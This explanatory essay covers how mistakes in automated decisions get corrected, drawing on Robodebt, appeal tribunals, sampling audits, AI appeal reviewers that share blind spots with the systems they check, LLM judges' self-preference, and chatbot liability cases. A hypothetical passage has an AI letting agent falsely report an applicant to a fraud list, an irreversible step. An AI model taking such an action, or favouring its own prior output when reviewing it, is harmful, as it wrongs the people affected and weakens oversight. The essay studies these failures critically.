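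The department's in-house lawyers warned in December 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) recounts the public inquiry's finding that the proposal sent to Cabinet a few months later avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. The government then asserted at least $1.763 billion of unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

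### 431 rulings

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. First-level hearings were private, the department normally did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the 431 decisions in March 2017. Before ruling, he asked the department questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written reply it did not answer two questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful.

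The department's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge his decision, and the department did not take it or any of the other adverse rulings to the tribunal's second level, where decisions are usually public. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 an official advised against one such challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected it. It did not mention the adverse rulings in later cases, so each new applicant and member had to work out the problem afresh.

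The rulings also did not circulate widely inside the department. Its most senior official never heard of them. The New Daily (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the inquiry she had not read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

Every stage of the appeal process worked for the people who got a favourable ruling, but the rulings did not help anyone else. There were 431 rulings and 433,000 people with false debts, or about one ruling for every thousand people. The full correction rate was higher than 0.1%, because other people got their debts cancelled earlier by sending in payslips or asking for an internal review.

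Nothing forced the department to either obey the tribunal or challenge its ruling. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it observed that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by doing either, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). That suggests a duty to follow or appeal, under which a deployer that loses on a point affecting many people must either apply the ruling to all of them or promptly ask a higher body to overturn it.

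### What ended the scheme, and what people got back

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. A class action began that month, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* attributes the end of the scheme to a Federal Court finding in late 2019 that it was unlawful. Thirty-two months had passed since Carney's ruling. In court, the hearing was public, and the department could not limit the order to one person's case.

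The government has since refunded debts or reduced them to zero. The 2021 settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest on the money taken. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, then revealed thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement with $475 million in compensation.

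Under the settlement, people who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without proving any loss. People who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the settlement scheme expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start on the individual ones in mid-2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

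The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. That is at most 29% of the 433,000 people with false debts, so more than two-thirds of them will get nothing from the second settlement, and unclaimed money will go back to the government. One objector told the court that the first settlement had not required registration and that many poor or marginalised people would not realise they now had to register. The judge approved the terms anyway. The objection looks sound, at least for people who repaid a debt, because they don't have to provide evidence and the government already has the records that identify them.

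The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

### Will the new tribunal do better?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing significant first-level welfare rulings, bringing them to senior officials' attention, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. A new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law, and its president must report recurring faults to ministers. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend, and it can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members must consider.

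Kyrou was confident that these powers together would have exposed Robodebt by 2017, though he was speaking as head of the body about to receive them. He acknowledged that a department can avoid a senior panel's ruling by settling the case on the applicant's terms, but said the president could still alert ministers. Access to the panel is also more restricted in welfare cases than in others, and the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry*, which began in 2025, is examining whether it should be.

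An early test involved *income apportionment*, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights, which the welfare agency used from the early 1990s until 2020. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the department was recalculating the affected debts, and the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law. Although this sounded like Robodebt, the dispute reached the High Court, which unanimously accepted the department's reading in June 2026, according to the Department of Social Services. An agency can be right to disagree with a tribunal, so it is better to require agencies to follow or appeal a tribunal's decisions than to require them always to follow.

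People with affected debts can now apply for up to $600 per debt. The debts are 19 years old on average. Victoria Legal Aid has called on the government to contact people directly, since few are likely to be watching for an announcement.

### Governing by statistics

Some legal scholars would say that Robodebt's critics expect too much of appeals. Jerry Mashaw argued in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of US disability claims, that the fairness of such a programme depends mostly on how the agency instructs, trains and checks the staff who make ordinary decisions. Few claimants reach a judge, and correcting one claimant's file does not correct the others. *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, forthcoming 2027) explains that, for Mashaw, due process lay in the "managerial design, oversight, and continuous improvement" of the system. The article argues that courts that handle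 masses of claims from people without lawyers should take on the same responsibility.

Evelyn Douek applied similar reasoning to platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that lawmakers picture moderation as a series of individual rulings on posts, each with its own appeal, and so neglect the earlier choices that determine most outcomes. One such choice is the confidence threshold for removing a post automatically. Lowering it can cause more wrong removals in an afternoon than an appeals team corrects in a year.

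*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to hearings. *Goldberg v. Kelly* rested on the idea that court-like rights would make agencies' decisions more accurate. US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined, many of them through court-like hearings, and the paper finds that accuracy is still poor. It therefore examines the usual alternative, *quality assurance*, in which an agency checks its own decisions and corrects the errors it finds.

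### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on claims by US veterans who have been refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, it had a team of full-time lawyers review a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could fix the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court above it sent back.

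Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. If the memos worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or won less often when they did. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups in nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

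The result is precise because tens of thousands of cases went through review. It does not rule out improvements in decisions that veterans did not appeal, because the court never saw them, but reducing reversals was one of the programme's two stated aims.

The study attributes the failure to the programme's other aim, which was to produce the Board's official accuracy rate. Each error the team flagged therefore made the Board look worse. The Board reported 94% accuracy, which the study concludes was wrong. If the team passed 94% of drafts, it sent memos on only about 6%, and even perfect corrections to those would hardly have changed the court's figures. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", Medical Xpress (2019) reported.

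So, like appeals, the management approach can fail to improve decisions even when conscientious people examine the files. Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that agencies should have to disclose enough for outsiders to verify such programmes. It would also help if the people who find errors to correct did not produce the figure politicians use to judge the agency. The Board still checks a random sample each month, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

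### Why an average does not answer the person

Even if the Board's accuracy really were 94%, that would not help a veteran in the other 6%. In US law the right to notice and a hearing belongs to the individual, a point that *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) builds on. An agency cannot satisfy that right by deciding other people's cases correctly. The money spent on hearings might prevent more mistakes if it were spent elsewhere, but the wronged person would then bear a known loss so that other people might avoid one.

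Another reply is practical. Managers measure what they have decided to care about, and the ministers behind Robodebt, itself a management project, cared about savings. Individual appeals raised the question of whether income averaging could prove a debt at all, and tribunal members answered it, while the department's own controls left it unanswered. Appeals are a good way to discover that a kind of error exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

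### Sampling the decisions nobody appealed

Because the people who appeal are not typical of those refused, the deployer has to pick decisions at random and have somebody decide each case again. The number it needs is

n = z²p(1 − p)/m²

where *p* is the error rate it expects, *m* is the margin of uncertainty it will accept, and *z* depends on how confident it wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point,

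n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The formula does not include the number of decisions the deployer makes, which matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. A deployer with 10,000 decisions could manage with about 1,540 checks, while one with ten million needs about 1,825. At ten minutes each, 1,825 checks take 304 hours, or two people's work for a month. When an AI agent made ten times as many decisions, the time the invented deployer spent on appeals rose from 4,000 hours to 40,000, but the time needed to check the sample would not have changed.

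If the checkers find 91 wrong decisions among the 1,825, the error rate is 5%, give or take a percentage point, so between 40,000 and 60,000 of a million decisions are wrong. The deployer corrected 2,700 of those, so its correction rate is between 4.5% and 6.8%.

A sample can also point to causes. If one badly written rule produces 10,000 of the wrong decisions, about 18 of them should turn up in the sample, enough for an attentive checker to notice that they look alike.

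The formula requires an initial guess at the error rate. If the true rate turns out to be 20%, the same 1,825 cases give a margin of nearly two percentage points instead of one, which is still precise enough to show that something is badly wrong.

### What a sample misses

The sample can hide errors that affect a small group. Suppose that 0.5% of the million decisions concern people with two surnames, and that the software gets 40% of these wrong because it confuses their records. Those errors would affect 2,000 people. The sample would contain about nine members of the group and three or four of the errors, and nobody would notice the pattern among the other 87 errors. The deployer can draw a separate sample from the group, and about 100 cases would measure its error rate to within ten percentage points. But someone first has to suspect that surnames matter, and would most likely learn this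 from a few complaints by the people affected.

Checkers also miss any error they share with the original decision. An auditor who tested Robodebt by repeating the department's arithmetic would have found hardly any mistakes, because the software did the averaging correctly. Checkers likewise miss a false record if they rely on the same file as the original decision. The US disability agency's accuracy check has this weakness because it looks only at the file. The remedy is to contact some of the people in the sample to ask what the file leaves out, and to have a lawyer outside the agency check the rule itself. Both take more than ten minutes a case, though a few hundred such checks would still be affordable.

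### When reversals should reopen other cases

A monthly sample is slow to catch a new fault. Appeals can reveal it sooner if reviewers record the reason for every reversal and someone tracks how often each reason comes up.

Suppose a deployer tracks 50 reasons, such as "record belongs to another person", and each normally leads to four reversals a week. The numbers will vary by chance, so the alarm has to be set well above four. If ordinary reversals arrive independently of one another, the choice looks like this:

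| Reversals for one reason in a week that set off the alarm | False alarms a year across all 50 reasons | Chance of catching, in its first week, a fault that triples the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 133 | 91% |
| 10 | about 21 | 76% |
| 12 | 2 or 3 | 54% |

An alarm threshold of ten seems reasonable if each alarm takes a day or two of work. With a threshold of 12, staff would be more likely to take an alarm seriously, but nearly half of such faults would run for at least another week. The delay matters because the invented deployer reverses only 3,000 of its 50,000 wrong decisions. Each reversal therefore represents about 17 wronged people, and 12 reversals in a week imply about 200.

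When the alarm sounds, the deployer stops making new decisions on that ground and checks a random 100 of the old ones, whether or not anyone appealed them. Halting does little harm when the decisions are demands for old debts, which can wait. Halting bans on dangerous accounts can do more harm than the error, so the deployer could instead have a person approve each new ban until the check is finished.

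Reopening every similar case is worthwhile when

q > c/H

where *q* is the share of them that are wrong, *c* is the cost of reviewing one, and *H* is the harm that a wrong decision does if it stands. With a review cost of $15 and harm of $500, the threshold is 3%. If 30 of the 100 turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, far above it. Suppose there are 4,000 such cases. Reviewing them all takes 667 hours and corrects about 1,200 mistakes, whereas waiting for appeals would correct about 65.

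Sometimes a deployer doesn't need to review cases one by one. If the method was unlawful, as averaging was, the deployer can cancel every decision that rested on it alone. If most of the decisions are wrong, as in Michigan's MiDAS system, the deployer can reverse them all and then reinstate the few it can prove were correct.

A deployer can avoid the alarm by splitting one reason into several, or by settling strong appeals before anyone records a reversal. Settlements should therefore count as reversals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Australian agencies made particularly little use of lessons from settled cases, and recommended that senior officials receive quarterly figures on both settlements and overturned decisions.

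One ruling from an outside tribunal that a method is unlawful should be enough to require a response, without nine more like it. The deployer could then have, say, 60 days to either appeal or follow the ruling in every case. With that deadline, Carney's ruling would have forced the choice by the middle of 2017, more than two years before Robodebts stopped.

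## AI reviewers and the rationing of human attention

Even after a deployer cancels every decision based on a faulty rule, it will still have appeals that depend on the facts of one person's case, such as whether hackers had taken over an account. It may receive far more of these than its staff can read. It can use AI to sort them, to prepare each file for the person who will decide it, or to decide them outright.

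Software that sorts appeals changes which ones staff read, but a person still makes every ruling. In the earlier example, an AI agent's ten million decisions led to 240,000 appeals, 50,000 of them from people it had wronged, and staff could read only 24,000. If staff chose appeals at random, they would read 5,000 from wronged people and, reversing 60% of those decisions as before, correct 3,000. If the software selected wronged people's appeals at twice the rate of chance, the same staff would correct 6,000. But if it ranks a valid appeal near the bottom, nobody will read it or learn of the mistake.

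An AI system could prepare an appeal for a human reviewer by fetching the login records, translating the user's statement and marking the fact in dispute. If that cut a ten-minute review to five, the same staff could read twice as many appeals. But a reviewer who works from a summary cannot notice what it leaves out, and if the summary includes a proposed answer, the reviewer may lean towards it, as the radiologists did with wrong AI suggestions. A deployer can check for both problems by giving some of the same appeals to a second reviewer who sees only the original file.

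When AI decides appeals, staff time no longer limits how many can be heard. This makes it the most tempting use of AI in appeals and the one that needs the most careful testing.

### What a second system adds

Suppose a deployer has made a million adverse decisions, 20,000 of them wrong, and everyone appeals. Staff who can read 24,000 appeals will see about 480 of the wrong decisions and, at the 60% success rate used earlier, reverse 288, leaving more than 19,700 in place. An AI reviewer can read all one million appeals. If it catches 80% of the mistakes, 4,000 wrong decisions will remain.

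This assumes that the AI reviewer is no more likely to go wrong on the cases the first system got wrong. If the two systems share some blind spots, the number of wrong decisions that survive is

E × [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

where *E* is the number of wrong decisions, *s* is the share of those errors that the reviewer shares with the first system, and *d* is the share of the other errors that it catches. With *E* at 20,000:

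| Share of errors in common (*s*) | Survive if the reviewer catches 80% of the others | Survive if it catches 95% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 8,000 | 5,750 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 10,500 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

When the AI reviewer and the system it checks share half their errors, three times as many wrong decisions remain after review as when they share none. Improving how well the reviewer catches the other errors then helps fairly little, because most of the remaining errors are shared ones that it cannot detect.

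Even so, the AI reviewer corrects 8,000 mistakes in that case, far more than the staff could. But it must not reverse decisions too easily. If it wrongly reverses just 1% of the 980,000 correct decisions, 9,800 people get something they were not entitled to, which is more than the 8,000 wronged people it helps. A shop could accept that for small refunds, but a platform might not want to restore thousands of fraudsters' accounts.

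The deployer can measure the share of wrong decisions that survive an appeal without knowing *s* and *d* separately. It gives the AI reviewer wrong decisions that people found in a random check, without saying they are wrong. The sample in the earlier example contained 91 of these. If the reviewer upheld 40, about 44% of all wrong decisions would survive an appeal, give or take ten percentage points.

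### How often models make the same mistakes

The closest published measurement of *s* comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 openly available models true and false statements, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, this happens with probability

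p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two equally accurate models, dividing this by *p* gives the share of one model's errors that the other repeats, ρ + (1 − ρ)p. This is the bracketed term in the survival formula, with *ρ* in place of *s* and *p* in place of 1 − *d*. The correlation between the models' written answers averaged 0.25. If each model accepted a fifth of false statements, that correlation would give the 8,000 survivors in the table.

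A natural precaution is to buy the AI reviewer from a different company than the agent it reviews. The researchers tested this by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a deployer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

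Better models do not necessarily make more varied errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. The 60% is not an estimate of *s*, because it leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong. But the higher agreement among more accurate models suggests that *s* could rise as models improve, even if they make fewer errors overall.

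Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could take it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A deployer that told someone "nine AI reviewers unanimously rejected your appeal" would be making the ruling sound much safer than it was.

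Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so in most of the vote's errors, the other models outvoted a correct one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including some of that year's strongest. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no voting scheme could have produced the right answers to those.

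People appear to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This gives some support to human review, but the usefulness of an appeal depends on how often a person repeats a model's mistake. These figures don't measure that, because they only compare models with models and people with people.

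All the models in these tests also saw the same material, but an appeal can add new evidence. If a user sends proof that someone in another country logged in to her account, even the original model might change its verdict. A deployer can therefore lower *s* by collecting better evidence, which may work better than switching to another model.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried a check that needs no human answers. They paired each statement with its opposite and asked models about the two separately. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them. For written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It cannot expose the rest, because in those cases both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In an appeal, the deployer could ask the AI whether the records show that the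 account holder wrote a post, and then, separately, whether they show that somebody else did. If the AI answers yes to both, the deployer should send the case to a person.

### Whether models favour their own work

If the same model decides a case and hears the appeal, it might also favour its original reasoning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

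That might reflect poor judgment rather than favouritism. To separate the two, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. The more capable of the 20 models in the study were often no fairer to rival answers than the less capable ones, and sometimes less fair. Asking the models to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

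Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspect that much of AI judges' reported bias toward their own answers arises because a model that cannot answer a question may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, whoever wrote them. They repeated four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose the replacement nearly as readily as their own answer, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

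When a reviewer upholds a bad decision, the remedy depends on the reason. Hiding who wrote the original decision could reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't help if the question is too hard for the model. A different model of similar ability might also fail on that question.

The same bias could affect how an AI reviewer reads the appeal itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written to ones by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. Someone who writes her own appeal might therefore do worse than someone who happened to use the same chatbot as the deployer. The deployer can reduce this risk by extracting the facts and evidence from each appeal into a standard form and having the AI rule on the form.

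### AI adjudicators in use and under test

The best-known AI adjudicator is the "AI arbitrator" launched in November 2025 by the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution in the United States. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, according to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026). A human arbitrator still reviews the draft and issues the award. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that both parties must agree to use the system.

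The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25% from its AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, so these figures must be estimates rather than results from completed cases. The time savings are also too small for a deployer that receives ten times as many appeals as its staff can read. Even if each appeal took 25% less time, the staff would have to leave most of them unread.

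The requirement for consent would be harder to apply to appeals. Two construction companies can each decide whether the savings justify the risk, but a banned user has usually accepted the platform's terms long before any dispute, and her only alternative to an AI reviewer may be no reviewer.

Courts may also object when an adjudicator relies too heavily on AI. A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award for this reason, a decision that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes as apparently novel. Law360 asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors such as invented cases. A deployer could make it detectable by recording which parts of a ruling AI drafted and what the reviewer changed.

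*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent had little effect on them, while the opposite was true of GPT-4o. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a later paper by Posner and Saran, used a case about a road accident. GPT-5 applied the legally correct rule every time, while federal judges had done so in only about half the cases.

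This is good evidence that AI could apply a clear rule to agreed facts, perhaps better than many judges do. But most of the appeals described so far were about the facts. HMRC, for example, had the right rule on living abroad but was wrong about who had boarded the plane. Indifference to sympathy also has drawbacks as well as advantages in benefits cases, because the law sometimes requires officials to forgive a debt if collecting it would be unfair.

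The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a research project announced on 1 October, may provide the most useful evidence on content moderation. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system, which uses *large language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Board thinks these models could reduce wrongful removals, give better explanations and treat less common languages more fairly, but warns that they struggle with sarcasm and coded language. It has asked the public how platforms should send cases to human reviewers and handle appeals.

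A second model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes on coded language in particular. If one model classifies "death to Khamenei" as a threat, another trained on much the same text may too. The Board could use its access to test this on posts that Meta has admitted it removed wrongly, measuring what percentage of the removals the new system would uphold on appeal. Publishing that percentage would reveal little about how the system works, and it would give users more information than an overall accuracy figure.

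### Which appeals should a person read?

However much AI helps, human time remains scarce, and a deployer needs some way to decide where to spend it. One reasonable rule ranks appeals by

priority = chance of error × harm if the decision stands ÷ minutes of review

Suppose an account closure has a 10% chance of being wrong, would do $2,000 of harm if it were, and takes 20 minutes to review. It scores 0.10 × 2,000 / 20 = 10. A refused $30 refund has a 40% chance of being wrong and takes three minutes to review, so it scores 0.40 × 30 / 3 = 4. The closure goes first, although the refusal is four times as likely to be wrong.

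The score is the expected harm, in dollars, that a minute of review would prevent if the reviewer caught every mistake, so it can also help a deployer decide how many reviewers to hire. If a ten-minute review costs $15, as in the earlier example, a minute costs $1.50. Both appeals are worth reviewing at that price, so the deployer should still get to the refund even though the rule puts it second.

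The invented deployer's fixed staff has 240,000 minutes for review each month. If 12,000 people appeal against account closures, their appeals take up all of it. Another 100,000 people could appeal over refunds, and nobody would read their appeals, although 40,000 of them are owed money. Together, those 40,000 people lose $1.2 million a month. Some can hardly spare $30, but even if the deployer counted their losses double, a refund would score 8 and still rank below an account closure. Once managers know that nobody checks refund decisions, they also have less reason to get them right.

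The deployer can partly address this by reserving a tenth of staff review time for appeals drawn at random from those the rule passes over. If these are all refund appeals, staff can review 8,000 of the 100,000, so each has an 8% chance of review. Staff would prevent $96,000 of harm in those 24,000 minutes, compared with $240,000 if they spent the time on closures. The $144,000 difference is 6% of the harm they could prevent by reviewing only closures.

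In return, the deployer learns how often and why its refund decisions are wrong. If one fault explains most of the mistakes, the deployer can repay everyone affected, including people whose appeals it never sampled. Without the random share, the 40% in the formula would be an untested guess.

The random draw should also include account closures that the software ranks low. Suppose the software cannot recognise hacked accounts and estimates a 1% chance of error for them when the true figure is 10%. Their appeals then score 1 instead of 10 and rank below every refund. In effect, the AI that misjudged these people the first time also keeps their appeals from staff, the only reviewers who might notice the mistake. A random sample is the simplest protection against this.

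A lottery does little for the appellants who aren't drawn. One of them may fairly object that her chance of a hearing should depend on her case rather than a draw. The deployer can reply that she has at least as good a chance as others with small claims, and that without the draw none of them would have a chance. It should also tell her that no person has read her appeal, and keep her file so that it can reopen the case if reviewing the sampled appeals reveals a fault. If the law gives her a right to human review, the deployer cannot use the ranking to refuse it.

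### Should an AI ruling be final?

The best argument for AI rulings is that waiting harms people. British disability claimants, for example, wait about eight months for a tribunal. Suppose an agency has wrongly stopped benefits for 1,000 people, and each will suffer $6,000 of damage during a nine-month wait for a hearing. An AI reviewer that repeats half the first system's errors and catches 80% of the others would restore payments to 400 people the same day, preventing $2.4 million of damage.

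The other 600 are no worse off if they keep their places in the queue for a hearing. But if the AI ruling is final, they lose nine months of back pay that they could have won at a hearing. At $1,000 a month, that comes to $5.4 million, more than twice what the quick rulings saved. They also lose the benefits they are owed after that.

Speed is therefore a good reason to let AI reverse decisions in the appellant's favour, at least where a mistaken reversal does little damage, but a much weaker reason to make its refusals final. The deployer should also pass refused appeals to the human queue automatically, because many people would give up after a second refusal, especially one with a fluent explanation. For small claims, the AI ruling will still be final in practice for almost everyone not selected in the random draw.

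The other main attraction of AI reviewers is consistency, since human adjudicators can differ enormously. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of US asylum decisions, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Such applicants would have good reason to prefer an AI judge that treated similar cases alike.

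But disagreement among adjudicators can also expose a bad rule. In the Robodebt cases, many tribunal members questioned income averaging while others accepted it. A single AI reviewer would probably have ruled the same way in every case. If it had rejected averaging, all those applicants would have benefited. If it had accepted averaging, which the department's own software used, no appeal would have gone against the department, and the department could have cited that record in defence of the scheme.

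## When an AI agent decides: who answers, and what can be undone

Suppose a property company tells an AI agent to fill a vacant flat. The agent reads 60 applications, asks a screening company's agent to score each applicant, and emails the applicants' former landlords. It refuses one woman because her payslip looks altered, reports her to a fraud list that other landlords use, and signs a lease with somebody else. Her payslip was genuine, but by the time she appeals a week later, the property company has switched its agent to a newer model and the new tenant has the keys.

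A scoring model would have produced one number, which the company could have recalculated. The agent reached its refusal through many steps, some of which another company's software carried out. Even if each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, at least one goes wrong in 18% of tasks. Most of these errors may be harmless, but a reviewer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which step to check. Reversing the refusal also does little for the woman, because the flat has gone and other landlords can still see the fraud report.

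An agent can affect three kinds of people. The *user*, such as the company's letting manager, gives the agent instructions. The *counterparty*, such as the woman, is on the other side of the transaction. An *outsider* has dealt with neither the agent nor its deployer. A man who shares the woman's name could be an outsider affected by the agent, if landlords who check the list take him for a fraudster.

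| | How they usually learn of a mistake | What they can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| User | They see the result | Their contract with the agent's supplier |
| Counterparty | They receive a refusal | Appeal rights, in fields such as credit, benefits and online accounts |
| Outsider | By accident, or never | Data protection law or an ordinary lawsuit |

Existing appeal rights mostly protect people who deal directly with the decision-maker. For example, a credit notice goes to the applicant, and a benefits hearing is for the claimant. The Digital Services Act is a partial exception because it also lets people challenge a platform's refusal to remove someone else's post, though they must first know the post exists.

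### Who has to answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot told him he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims made after travel. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

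Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was legally separate and responsible for itself, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

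The result is surely right. A chatbot owns nothing, so a customer with a claim only against the chatbot could collect no money. But the case settles less than its fame suggests. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case was also easy, because the same company ran the website, supplied the wrong answer and refused the refund. California has since enacted a similar principle in AB 316, which bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

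It is harder to say who answers for a decision when one company makes it and another supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

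In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims proceed. US discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" (someone who acts on the employer's behalf) as well as the employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII* quotes the judge as noting that the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". On this reasoning, a supplier becomes more answerable as its software plays a larger part in decisions, so suppliers of AI agents would find it hard to argue that their products are mere tools.

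The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, but on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that its customers decide whom to reject and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

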